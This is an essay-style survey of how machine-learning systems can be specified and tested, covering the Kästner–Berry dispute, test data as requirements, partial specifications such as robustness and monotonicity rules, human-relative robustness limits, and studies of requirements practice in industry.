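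Kästner and colleagues contrast this with a program that prepares tax returns. One component computes the income, another computes the deductions, and a third writes the text. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income component is to blame. They add that fixing a bug in one component should never make the whole program less correct, though it may expose bugs elsewhere. This is a little too strong, because two bugs can cancel out. If one component overstates the income by $1,000 and another overstates the deductions by the same amount, the taxable income is right until somebody fixes one of them. But the programmer can then use the specification to find the other bug, while the captioning team has nothing comparable to use.

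Giving each model its own threshold helps only to a degree, since accuracy, in the words of Kästner and colleagues, "does not compose nicely". If every component in a chain is right on every valid input, so is the chain, but error rates give a much weaker guarantee. Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, contains 18 learned models. If 18 models formed a single chain, and each handled 95 percent of the same test cases correctly when given correct input, the chain might be right on as few as 10 percent of those cases, because each model might fail on different ones. If the teams tested their models on different data, we could not be sure of even 10 percent.

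Ordinary components can also interfere with each other. Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. One replaces the marker "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather marker and the page comes out garbled, even though each plugin does what its description requires. Specifications make it easier to combine components and assign blame, but they don't guarantee that the combination works.

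### Test data as requirements, training data as design

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, three engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, agree that current models lack a requirements specification. To fill this gap, they propose treating the test data as a model's requirements specification and the training data as its design specification.

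Developers usually collect one large set of data and split it into a part for training and a part for testing. The two parts then resemble each other, but nobody has established that either resembles what the system will meet on the road. Kuwajima and colleagues would reverse the order. The developers first describe the conditions in which the system will work and decide what share of the test data each condition should have. They then collect test data to match, and the company that ordered the model has to agree to them. (A requirement that named only an amount of data would be of little use, since somebody could meet it with a million generated rows.)

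Next, the developers build the training data so that the model does well on the test. These data are the design in the sense that engineers can choose a model's examples, and add more where it performs badly, but cannot choose its internal numbers by hand.

Kuwajima and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a model that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles. The specification defines the make-up of the test data and the performance the model must reach in each condition.

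| Condition | Share of the test data | Pedestrians to recognise | Vehicles to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

Pedestrians have priority on fine days because there are many of them then. Separate figures for each condition prevent good results in one from hiding bad results in another. If pedestrians appear in the four conditions in the same proportions as the data, the table implies that the model recognises 88 percent of them overall. A model that recognised 96 percent by day and 76 percent at night would have the same overall rate but fall far short of the specification at night.

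The example goes well beyond treating test data as the specification. The percentages in the last two columns are acceptance criteria, which cannot be inferred from the images. Kuwajima and colleagues also want separate checks for properties that test data do not measure, such as whether a tiny change to an image changes the answer.

Choosing the conditions is hard too. Weather and time of day give four combinations, but a catalogue of computer-vision hazards that Kuwajima and colleagues mention has 1,469 entries, which form more than a million possible pairs. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues still describe specifying data requirements as a challenge, and propose deriving them from cause-and-effect diagrams that record what experts already know.

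### What Google Translate was supposed to do

*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) considers whether training data can be a specification. The essay is written as a classroom discussion among pupils who hold different views about programming errors. Their teacher brings up an incident from January 2016, when Google Translate began to translate the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the name of the Russian foreign minister as "sad little horse". The system had picked up the language that some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea.

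Tau, who believes that programmers should prove their programs correct, denies that this was an error, because Google Translate followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Alpha, who favours testing, objects that this would be true only if the specification had been to run that algorithm on text from the Ukrainian internet. Omega suggests that the real specification was to produce a good and accurate translation, which Tau dismisses as "more of a marketing slogan than a specification".

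Tau's objection resembles Berry's complaint that the stop-sign task has no actionable specification. But Alpha has the stronger argument about the training data. If the algorithm and its data were the specification, "Mordor" would be a correct translation, and so would anything else the model had properly learned from its sources. Google's users wanted an accurate translation, and the data were a means to that end. Kuwajima and colleagues are therefore right to call training data a design specification. A design helps people build a system, but a customer does not need it to decide whether to accept the system. Berry's list of what a specification should contain also includes training data, although two detectors trained on different data could meet the same criteria on the same gold set.

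Another pupil, Beta, distinguishes a mistake, which is an error in thinking through the specification, from a failure, in which the programmer encoded the right idea badly. On this account, the program contained a mistake if Google had to change the algorithm, but neither a mistake nor a failure if Google only had to delete some offensive text. Epsilon finds it strange that we must know the repair before we can classify the error. Beta concludes that the data need a specification of their own.

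The pupils also discuss tests as a specification. Epsilon remarks that nobody ever quite knows whether a specification is complete, since no one would think of ruling out "Mordor" until it appeared. Alpha then points out that, oddly, if the tests are the specification, a wrong output that none of them covers is no longer a failure of the program. The programmer corrects the specification by adding a test for it. Likewise, if test images are the whole specification, a detector that passes them is correct even if the car misses stop signs on the road, and each miss shows only that the images were incomplete.

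### Rules for the people who label

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, offer part of what Beta asks for. Their method uses two documents to specify annotation, the work of marking what each example shows. In the first, the parties agree on the purpose of the system, the composition of the data, the classes, the quality checks and who may change the rules. The second turns these agreements into individual instructions, each of which states a situation, what the annotator must do, the reason and a way to check the result.

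Peng and colleagues try the method on a simplified case from the car industry, an emergency brake for city traffic. Several of the rules settle questions that different people would answer differently:

- Annotators ignore a person's reflection in a shop window, because it could make the car brake for nothing.
- They label a wheelchair user as a rider and add a special mark, because wheelchairs move more slowly than scooters and bicycles.
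- They draw the box around the whole estimated body of a half-hidden pedestrian, down to the feet, because the software that predicts the person's path needs to know where the feet are.

Rules like these somewhat weaken Kästner's contrast with the tax code, because people who agree on a rule decide how to label a whole class of images at once. But the rules are still instructions for people. An annotator has to recognise a reflection before ignoring it, and nobody has specified how to do that in terms of pixels.

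In the example, at least 10 percent of the road users in the data must be wheelchair users and at least 5 percent must be children. The annotators deliver 1,000 images a week, and a quality team checks a tenth of them. The client may reject a batch unless the annotators marked more than 99 percent of the road users and distinguished pedestrians from riders with more than 95 percent precision.

To evaluate the method, Peng and colleagues examined 18 kinds of annotation error known from the car industry, which have 44 causes in total. They judged that the first document addresses 29 of the causes and the second 18, with some overlap. They take this to suggest that many errors come from poor agreement about the task rather than careless work. But they have not yet measured whether annotators who follow the method make fewer errors, and they do not expect it to prevent errors caused by fatigue.

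Like Berry's specification for a system, the specification for the labels contains measures, acceptable values and reasons that depend on the use. The quality team also needs correct labels to compare the annotators' work against, and people have to produce those too. A specification of the data can make human judgement more consistent, but it does not replace it.

### What a set of examples leaves out

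Even if the labels are as good as people can make them, a customer who received only the examples would face several problems.

Most obviously, the examples specify correct outputs only for the inputs they contain. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, point out that it would be very easy to build a system that handles all the available data but often fails on anything else. For example, a program could simply store every test image with its label. Developers prevent this by keeping the test data out of training, but that rule is not part of the data. It also makes test data an unusual specification. Programmers normally study the specification while writing a program, whereas a supplier who studied the test images too closely could train a model to pass on those images alone. The two companies in Kuwajima and colleagues' proposal would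 do better to agree on the description of the test data and let the customer keep the images.

Even a large set of examples may fit several different rules. Kästner describes models for detecting cancer in scans that learned to use the scanner number shown in each image. Doctors used mobile scanners for patients too ill to move, so scans from those machines were more likely to show cancer. The examples fit a rule of looking for tumours and also, to a large extent, a rule of looking for mobile scanners. People know which rule they want from the purpose of the system, not from the examples.

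Wrong labels also limit how strict an acceptance criterion can sensibly be. If 100 labels in a test set of 10,000 images are wrong, a perfect detector will disagree with those labels and score 99 percent. Under a contract that requires 99.5 percent, the customer would have to reject this detector but could accept one that reproduced half of the labeling errors and made no others.

Finally, the examples do not determine how many errors are tolerable. Taken literally, a set of labeled images requires the right answer for every image, and almost no useful model would pass. If the customer accepts less, somebody has to choose a threshold and decide whether a missed pedestrian counts for more than a false alarm. Kuwajima and colleagues address this with their required percentages. Their approach is close to Berry's proposal but gives more attention to the make-up of the test data.

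### How much of the dispute is about words

Kästner's disagreement with Berry is harder to settle, because they hardly disagree about what to do. Suppose a hospital will accept any system with a recall of at least 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, and it is considering the system from the first section that finds 90 of 100 tumours. Berry would conclude that the system satisfies its specification, while Kästner would conclude that, as far as anyone can tell from the test, it fits the hospital's needs. Both would compute the same figures from the same scans, and the hospital would buy the system in either case.

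Kästner and Berry mean different things by "specification". For Kästner, it has to determine whether the output for a given input is correct, while for Berry it has to determine whether the system as a whole is acceptable. A recall threshold meets Berry's requirement but not Kästner's.

Other researchers' usage is no more settled. Lavazza and Morasca write that a model "has been correctly implemented" when its accuracy on the available data exceeds a minimum. They are judging the results and not the code, so if a programmer set up the learning algorithm wrongly but happened to get a better model, they would count it as correct. They add that correctness on the available data does not imply correctness in use, a caution that Kästner would share.

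Kästner's account of ordinary software leaves room for Berry's usage. He writes that testers do not tolerate approximate or occasionally wrong results "unless explicitly allowed by the specification". A customer could allow a detector to miss one sign in a hundred. Kästner might answer that such a clause permits wrong outputs without identifying them, so a tester still needs people to decide which outputs are wrong. That is true, and Berry's gold set exists for this purpose.

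The pupils in Petricek's dialogue reach a similar point. Tau insists that software is either correct or incorrect. The others describe systems that expect some parts to crash and restart them automatically. Tau accepts these systems because crashes that the design allows for are no longer errors. A tolerated miss can likewise stop counting as an error, though the consequences are the same for the person whose tumour the system missed.

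### Contracts, blame and reuse

The choice of words affects what people expect, and it matters most when several parties are involved. A supplier wants to know before delivery what the customer will have to accept. If the parties agree on the test conditions and thresholds in advance, they also divide the risk. The supplier is responsible if the model misses a threshold. If the model passes and still disappoints, whoever chose the thresholds or test data at fault is responsible. Ordinary contracts make the same distinction between verification and validation. If all evaluation is validation, the distinction disappears, and a supplier who has promised only a model that fits can argue with the customer indefinitely. The parties could still write thresholds into a contract under Kästner's view, but the contract would then serve as a specification, and it would be odd not to call it one.

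Kästner's view is better for assigning blame. A user who reports one wrong date can demand a repair to next_date. But if the specification lets a detector miss one stop sign in a hundred, somebody has to count the misses before a user can demand a repair. Berry's specification would not have helped assign blame for the blender either, since all three models could have met their thresholds and still produced that caption together. People who hear that a system is "correct" may not realise that it can still get their own case wrong.

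The word "correct" misleads most when a component is reused. A programmer can move next_date from a calendar to a payroll system without retesting it because its specification covers every date, whereas a threshold holds only for inputs like those in the test. When the researchers corrected the detector in the captioning system, the unchanged language model received different inputs. Berry's stop-sign examples lead to the same conclusion, since he refuses to let the collector serve as the detector. A developer who calls a learned component correct therefore has to say for which inputs, for which use and within which limits.

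Kästner and colleagues suggest recording such information in the structured documents that some developers already publish about their models and datasets. They also urge researchers to find out what else they can specify about a learned model, "however partial" the result. For instance, a photo caption should always be short, and a program can check its length without knowing the right caption.

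## The view that part of the task can be specified exactly

In the research workshop report *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues urge researchers to look for more properties that are as easy to check as the length of a caption. They accept that nobody can completely specify a pedestrian detector, for example, and recommend writing partial specifications instead. A partial specification is a checkable property that every correct system must have, but that does not guarantee a system is correct.

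Ordinary software has partial specifications too. A program that reads from a file it has not opened is faulty whatever its purpose, so one tool can check any program for this mistake. Devanbu and colleagues would like to find equally general properties of learned models. For now, developers have to write properties for each task, such as a limit on how far a steering model may turn the wheel.

A partial specification φ is a larger set that contains all of f\*, the set of acceptable input-output pairs. If a pair (i, f(i)) is outside φ, it is also outside f\*, so a tester can conclude that the output is wrong without knowing the right one. A pair inside φ may be right or wrong. Partial specifications are useful where labels are scarce, because a computer can check them on millions of unlabelled inputs.

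### Answers that a machine can check

For some tasks, no known method always finds an answer, but a program can check any proposed answer. For example, a mathematician can state a theorem in a formal language such as Lean. A proof checker then verifies each step of a proposed proof in the same way, whether a person or a learned model found it.

Sorting is a simpler case. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues survey properties that people have stated for neural networks. They point out that an ordinary, complete specification applies to a network that has learned to sort. The output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. One misplaced item is a bug, just as one wrong date is a bug in next_date. So using machine learning does not itself make a specification impossible. But Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification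 very hard, if not impossible, to write for tasks that imitate human perception.

Even with a perfect check, some of the earlier questions remain. A proof checker rejects every wrong proof, but a customer also wants to know how often the system finds a proof, so somebody has to choose an acceptable success rate. The formal statement may also differ from what the mathematician meant, in which case the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

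*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls writing software specifications a significant challenge, because someone has to translate what users want into a formal language. *SpecGuard* (2026) tests automated translation on 349 software repair tasks in which the description of the problem conflicts with a test used to grade the repair. Its tool turns the description into a Lean specification, formalizes the test separately, and tries to establish that the two conflict. Over six runs, it succeeded in 1,301 of 2,094 attempts, or 62 percent.

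The failures varied with the task. Verdicts were wrong 27.4 percent of the time when the answer depended on data that the test sets up beforehand, but only 2.2 percent of the time when it depended on a complicated algorithm. However, 68.9 percent of the runs with a complicated algorithm ended without a verdict. One specification ran to about 190 lines because it had to include a complete text-encoding method. Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, 69 percent arose in matching the specification to the test, and 20 percent came from a specification that was incorrect or too narrow.

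### Rules about a single output

The simplest kind of property says that if an input x meets a condition P, then the output y must meet a condition Q:

for all x, if P(x) then Q(x, y), where y = f(x).

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with rules of this kind. A model draws boxes around the things it detects in 22 traffic videos, each about eight minutes long, and gives each box labels from a list of 41. The data come with 243 logical rules about which labels can go together. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time, and it cannot move.

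At least 89 percent of the predictions from six models trained in the usual way broke at least one rule, no matter how confident a model had to be before it output a label. One model labeled a traffic light as red, then as both red and green in the next frame. Some labels in the training data also broke rules, such as those marking vehicles as both approaching and driving away. Checking against rules can therefore reveal mistakes in the labels as well as in a model.

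Giunchiglia and colleagues want developers to write such requirements before they collect any data. They also mention models built so that no output can break a given set of rules. The guarantee covers only those rules, so a model could label every red light green without breaking a rule about combinations of labels.

A program can check these rules because they compare labels with other labels. It cannot check a rule such as "if the image contains a stop sign, the car must slow down" until someone defines a stop sign in terms of pixels. Defining it as a red octagon with the word STOP on it does not solve the problem, because the program then needs definitions of both the octagon and the word as they appear in shade, in snow or at an angle.

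*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network in place of the missing definition. For example, a rule might require the network that chooses driving commands to output "decelerate" whenever a second network reports a stop sign, and a computer can check whether it does. The paper suggests that regulators or product-safety certifiers such as Germany's TÜV could supply these reference networks. But the second network also makes mistakes, and deciding whether it is good enough raises the original problem again.

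Rules about safety raise the same difficulty. *AutoSpec* (2026) presents a tool that maintains safety rules for agents, which are language models that run code or control a robot. People mark some of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and the tool edits the rules that got these cases wrong. The edited rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93 in two settings. A computer can apply such a rule exactly, but the rule only approximates what people mean by "unsafe". It will sometimes forbid a harmless action, so a system can break the rule and still be correct.

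### Changes that should make no difference

Another way to avoid defining a stop sign is to require that the answer stay the same when a change to the image should not matter. The most studied version concerns changes too small to notice. For a given image x, it requires

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than some limit β.

Researchers call this local robustness because it concerns only the surroundings of one image. Devanbu and colleagues show that a classifier required to be robust around every possible image can give only one answer. A photograph with a stop sign can be turned into one without a stop sign in steps smaller than β. Since no step may change the answer, both photographs must get the same answer. The same argument works for any two images. A classifier that gives more than one answer must therefore violate the requirement near the boundary between answers. In practice,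 testers check robustness around a small sample of images.

Exact specifications can also allow exceptions. *Vehicle* (2022), which compares languages for writing properties of neural networks, mentions one in which a developer can require that no more than 10 percent of inputs violate a property. Like a limit on the error rate, this condition applies to the inputs as a group, but checking it doesn't require labels.

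Seshia and colleagues also list changes that alter an image's pixels a lot but are irrelevant to the task. A model that detects cars should give the same answer when the car appears further to the left or larger. They warn that robustness to tiny changes is not enough, since some wrong answers matter much more than others to the system that uses the model. They would prefer to describe changes to the scene, such as the positions of other cars, and generate images from that description.

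### Comparing several answers

Some properties describe how the output should change when the input does. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a model that approves loans. If two applicants differ only in income and the model approves the one with the lower income, it should also approve the other. This can be checked without knowing whether either applicant deserves the loan.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested a property of this kind on medical predictions. They used records from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 people, to train models that predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. Anyone who develops diabetes within three years has also done so within four, so the predicted risk must not fall as the period gets longer. Two simple kinds of model broke this rule at least once for about 20 percent of patients, while neural networks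 and XGBoost, another popular method, did so for more than 99 percent. The model that predicted five-year risk least accurately broke the rule least often, so accuracy was not a reliable indicator of how often a model would break it.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 4 percent within one year, 6 percent within two and 5 percent within three. At least one of the last two figures is wrong, but the rule does not show which. A programmer could make every prediction obey the rule by raising any figure that is lower than an earlier one to match it, so the 5 becomes a 6. The doctor would no longer see a contradiction, but the prediction might be less accurate.

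*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) introduces Nomos, a language for specifying properties that compare k outputs of a model. The tester states how the inputs must be related, writes code that runs the model on them, and states what must hold for the outputs. The paper's examples compare two outputs for handwritten digits, two for hotel reviews, and twenty for a program that lands a simulated spacecraft.

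Such comparisons may also help trace a failure to its source, which the team with the blender caption could not do. *SETA* (2026) tests a vision system for driverless trains, with an object detector and five classifiers that examine what the detector finds. The tester distorts an image and checks each model separately. One rule allows the distorted image to activate only classifiers that the original also activated. If the detector breaks this rule, it has reported something that was not in the original. The tester can identify this fault without a specification of correct detection.

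These comparisons are necessary for correctness only if each input has one acceptable answer. If people disagree about whether a faded sign still counts as a stop sign, a correct detector could detect a stop sign in one image but not in a slightly darker copy. Developers who still want consistent answers have to specify consistency as a separate requirement.

### Specifying the car instead

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest leaving the learned component without an exact specification and specifying the system around it. A self-driving car should keep a minimum distance Δ from every object while it is moving. The later survey by Seshia and colleagues writes this as

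always: if the car is moving, then distance(car, object) > Δ.

The condition describes the street, not the pixels or the model that interprets them, so it is closer to what Zave and Jackson call a requirement. Under this condition, a misclassified image matters only if the car then gets too close to something.

This property is also partial, and a car that never moves satisfies it. It also gives no requirements for a supplier who delivers only the camera software. Seshia and colleagues can use the property to work out which images are worth testing, but they say that this guides the search for failures and does not specify the network.

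### If a human can see it

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, develop a partial specification for image recognition, from the definition to the test. They start from the principle that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's either. For example, people can still see the car in a photograph when frost covers much of the image. Earlier tests mostly used changes that people can hardly see, or a few preset strengths of each effect.

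Hu and colleagues first needed a common scale, because the same setting has different effects on different images. Brightening a dark photograph may make a car easier to see, while brightening an already bright one may hide it. They use two existing formulas for image quality. One, called VSNR, estimates whether a viewer can see any difference at all. The other, VIF, estimates how much of the visual information survives, with 1 meaning all of it. The visual change from an image x to its altered version x′ is

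Δv(x, x′) = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the image;

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise.

The scale runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, for an image in which nothing of the original remains visible.

They then define two requirements. Correctness-preservation says that the model must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, as long as the visual change is no greater than a limit t_c:

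m(t_c) ≥ m₀,

where m₀ is the accuracy on the originals and m(t_c) is the accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c. The tester needs the right answers to calculate it.

Prediction-preservation needs no right answers. It uses the share s of images for which the model gives the same answer before and after the change:

s(t_p) ≥ s₀.

Here s(t_p) is the share for altered images with Δv ≤ t_p, and s₀ is the same share for the least altered images. Hu and colleagues do not require 100 percent agreement, because a model may not reach it even on minimally altered images.

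The limits t_c and t_p come from an experiment with about 2,000 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. Hu and colleagues prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of eight kinds of change that can cause hazards on the road. Five people judged every image, which gave 40,000 judgements of altered images and 40,000 of originals. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so the figures for how often human answers stayed the same compare different people's answers. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by the amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse.

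| Change | Limit for correctness (t_c) | Limit for unchanged answers (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |

For frost, therefore, up to a visual change of 0.84 a model must be as accurate as it is on clear images, and up to 0.91 its answers must be as stable as they are under minimal frost. These limits hardly changed when Hu and colleagues recalculated them from random subsets of the images. But they do not apply to a different kind of image. Both limits were 0.61 for frost on the tiny, blurry pictures of another dataset.

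### The check on ResNet50

To test a model, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 images, alter them within the limit, and calculate the average drop in accuracy, m₀ − m(t_c), and its standard deviation σ. The model passes if

drop + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0.

The second term allows for chance, so that a pass gives 95 percent confidence that the true drop is zero or less.

For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and Gaussian noise (random speckles), the drop in accuracy was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. The sum is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, which is above zero. For unchanged answers it is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085, also above zero. Hu and colleagues write that ResNet50 does not satisfy either requirement, but strictly, the test only failed to show that it does. The measured drop in accuracy is smaller than one standard deviation, so there may be no real drop.

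With that much sampling error, the test was almost certain to end this way. To pass, ResNet50 had to be about one percentage point more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals, but it was already right on 99.53 percent of the originals, so it could improve by less than half a point. Larger batches would reduce the sampling error and make the result more informative.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested passed with 95 percent confidence. They attribute this to training data that did not cover the range of changes people tolerate. On the tiny pictures, contrast changes that did not affect people reduced one model's accuracy from 99.4 to 91.3 percent. Other models came close. One kept 99.27 percent of its answers under frost, above the required 99.0, but did not pass once the test allowed for chance. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence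 about current ones.

### Later measurements

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. Instead of stopping where people begin to struggle, they cover the whole range of visual change from 0 to 1 and plot accuracy against it for people and for each model. Their main index is

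1 − (average shortfall of the model) / (average accuracy of people),

where the shortfall at any level is how far the model falls below people, and counts as zero if the model does better. If people average 80 percent over the range and the model's shortfall averages 10 points, the index is 1 − 10/80 = 0.875. A model that is never worse than people scores 1. No model fully matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency, although a few did slightly better at certain levels.

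An average can still hide failures on images that people find easy. The requirement "if a human can see it, so should your system", read literally, applies to each image. Correctness-preservation would let a model stop recognizing ten cars that everyone can still see if it started recognizing ten others. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) examined which images people and models get wrong, using 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Models typically beat people on undistorted images, but no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched one another's. People did no better than chance on the most distorted images, so those images are of little use for such comparisons.

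Developers still have to choose which changes to test. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) argue that writing a requirement for every way a camera image can degrade would be unmanageable and leave gaps anyway. They propose combining a list of causes of camera noise with an analysis of the situations a vehicle encounters, and call this an initial step.

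### Right on a third of the images

A model can have these properties and still be useless. Hu and colleagues illustrate correctness-preservation with three photographs and six brightened versions of them. ResNet50 classifies one of the three originals and two of the six brightened images correctly, so its accuracy is one third on both sets and it satisfies the requirement. It fails prediction-preservation because it gives the same answer for only five of the six brightened images, compared with three out of three for the smallest changes.

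A worse model would satisfy both. If a program answers "no car" to every image, its answers never change, and its accuracy stays the same as long as the share of cars does. A better model can even violate correctness-preservation when a worse one satisfies it. A model that falls from 99 percent accuracy on clear images to 95 percent on frosty ones violates it, while a model with 80 percent on both satisfies it, even though the first is more accurate on both kinds of image. Shen and colleagues' index avoids this problem when applied to accuracy, because it compares the model with people and not with its own performance on clear images.

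The remedy is to combine the property with a criterion for overall accuracy. Suppose a specification requires at least 99 percent accuracy on the original images and also requires correctness-preservation for frost. Then

m(t_c) ≥ m₀ ≥ 99 percent,

so the model must also reach 99 percent on frosty images up to the human limit. Neither condition would guarantee this alone.

A specification can similarly combine prediction-preservation with a threshold, without needing labels for the altered images. If a model is right on 99 percent of the originals and keeps its answer on 98 percent of them after frost is added, it must be right on at least 97 percent of the frosty versions. At worst, the 1 percent of wrong answers and the 2 percent of changed answers fall on different images. This assumes that frost never changes the right answer. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*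 (2026) also uses consistency when there are no labels, applying controlled changes to images to estimate how well a detector is performing under current conditions.

Partial specifications thus supplement Berry's measures and thresholds but cannot replace them. They can rule out some errors, such as classifying a light as both red and green, and they can extend a threshold to unlabeled images.

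## Why the research literature has left the question unclear

Berry's complaint about the literature came from his conversations with AI developers. They shrugged when he asked how to write a specification for their systems, and again when he asked which values of their measures were good enough.

*Origins of RE for AI* (Berry, 2023) recounts an exchange from a graduate seminar Berry taught in 2019. He had asked the doctoral students in AI to prepare talks on requirements, hoping to learn what they considered a specification. They named general virtues such as completeness, consistency and robustness. Berry asked one of them how he knew that his system was correct. "You don't!" the student answered, and added that it probably wasn't. He explained that developers keep revising a system until its recall and precision are good enough, and that they guess what is good enough.

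This is an anecdote, and Berry tells it to introduce his own solution. He doesn't say how many developers he asked, and a doctoral student may never have had to hand a system over to a customer. But it suggests that developers measure their systems without writing down which values would be acceptable, and studies of real projects can check whether they do.

### What projects write down

Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each: two in research, one in automotive software and one in finance. The most experienced, with over 20 years in the field, insisted that a successful project needs clear requirements and above all a specified measure. But he found that customers "don't understand the performance measures". He had had better results with lift, which is precision divided by prevalence. If 15 percent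 of the people in the data are women between 20 and 40, a model that identifies them with 60 percent precision has a lift of 4, so its choices are right four times as often as random ones. Customers may find lift easier to understand, but they cannot tell from the lift alone whether 4 is enough.

Vogelsang and Borg concluded that data scientists were making most of the decisions, including those that require knowledge of the customer's business. They recommended that a specification state targets for the chosen measures but gave no method for setting those targets. The study included only four interviews, so it shows that such views existed in 2019 but not how common they were.

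Later surveys reached more people. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) reports an international survey of practitioners. Project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work, and they recorded it mostly in interactive notebooks, documents that mix code, results and comments. The problems reported included unclear goals and customers who took little part or expected too much. *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (2024), which analyses the Brazilian answers, describes the questionnaire, in which only five of the 17 questions on practice dealt specifically with requirements.

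For the thesis *Understanding and Managing Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, Habibullah (2023) interviewed ten practitioners and researchers, analysed 30 survey responses, and held group interviews with 19 people from five car companies. He concludes that neither industry nor research has a well-organised way to define and measure qualities such as fairness, safety and reliability for learned systems. He recruited the survey's participants partly through his own contacts and social media, so they may not be typical.

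*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) provides the evidence closest to Berry's anecdote, drawn from the documents of a single public-sector project and from interviews. The project had no shared numerical threshold for accepting the model's classification. Its documents contained 61 criteria, mostly technical measures and checks that functions worked. Only one recorded a judgement about the subject matter, and the team had formalized none of its 17 success criteria. Judgements about whether the results were good enough came up mainly in the interviews, and political endorsement also mattered. The team had switched to a method that learns from labeled examples partly so that it could calculate measures, but nobody set thresholds for them.

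### Methods for writing specifications

Researchers have proposed many ways to specify learned systems, but only recently. The literature survey *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) observes that earlier work had mostly used AI to help with requirements. *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* (Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) still lists specifying and validating requirements for AI among the field's difficulties. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* calls requirements engineering the least studied phase of development.

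The newest review of specification methods is *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, by Breda, Valle and colleagues. Their search in December 2025 returned 519 results, from which they read 48 papers in full and kept 23, the oldest from 2019. Nineteen of the 23 propose or extend a method, but only two of those supply tools for it, and the reviewers found no consensus on which method to use. Many of the methods extend diagrams that engineers already draw of stakeholders' goals or of a program's structure. Others describe the data a model needs. The reviewers asked which methods and tools exist, but not whether a tester could use the resulting specification to accept or reject a system.

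Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, in *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, list 45 concerns for specification writers to consider, from storage to accountability. Eight software professionals helped improve the list in a focus group. One of the concerns is acceptable performance, with the example "accuracy ≥ X%, precision ≥ Y%, recall ≥ Z%". Villamizar and colleagues correctly point out that Berry deals only with the model's performance, but Berry also suggests how to choose values for X, Y and Z.

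The catalogue later grew into PerSpecML, which covers 60 concerns. In *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026) tried PerSpecML as part of RefineML, a method that divides work on a model into stages, each with its own measures and acceptance criteria. A team spent six months using the method to build fraud detection for EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company. The first model the team deployed did better than EXA's existing solution.

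Afterwards, Romao and colleagues collected the views of ten team members, the project lead and a manager at EXA. Most found the method useful, especially for communication between the team and the company. However, some developers found the initial specification long, and the team returned to it less often than planned. Participants saw a risk that it would become a "dead document" unless an experienced person guided the work. Here that person was Romao, the first author. The study had no comparison project, so readers cannot tell from it how much the specification contributed to the result.

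### Requirements from documents that already exist

Many developers publish information that could go into a specification. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, and a data sheet describes a dataset. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) tried to turn ten documents of each kind, with more than 1,200 sentences in all, into requirements using three established templates. EARS and Rupp's template supply sentence patterns for individual requirements. Volere is a longer form with fields for reasons, risks and acceptance criteria as well.

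| Average over ten documents | Model cards | Data sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences relevant to requirements | 83% | 88% |
| Relevant sentences that fit EARS | 60% | 63% |
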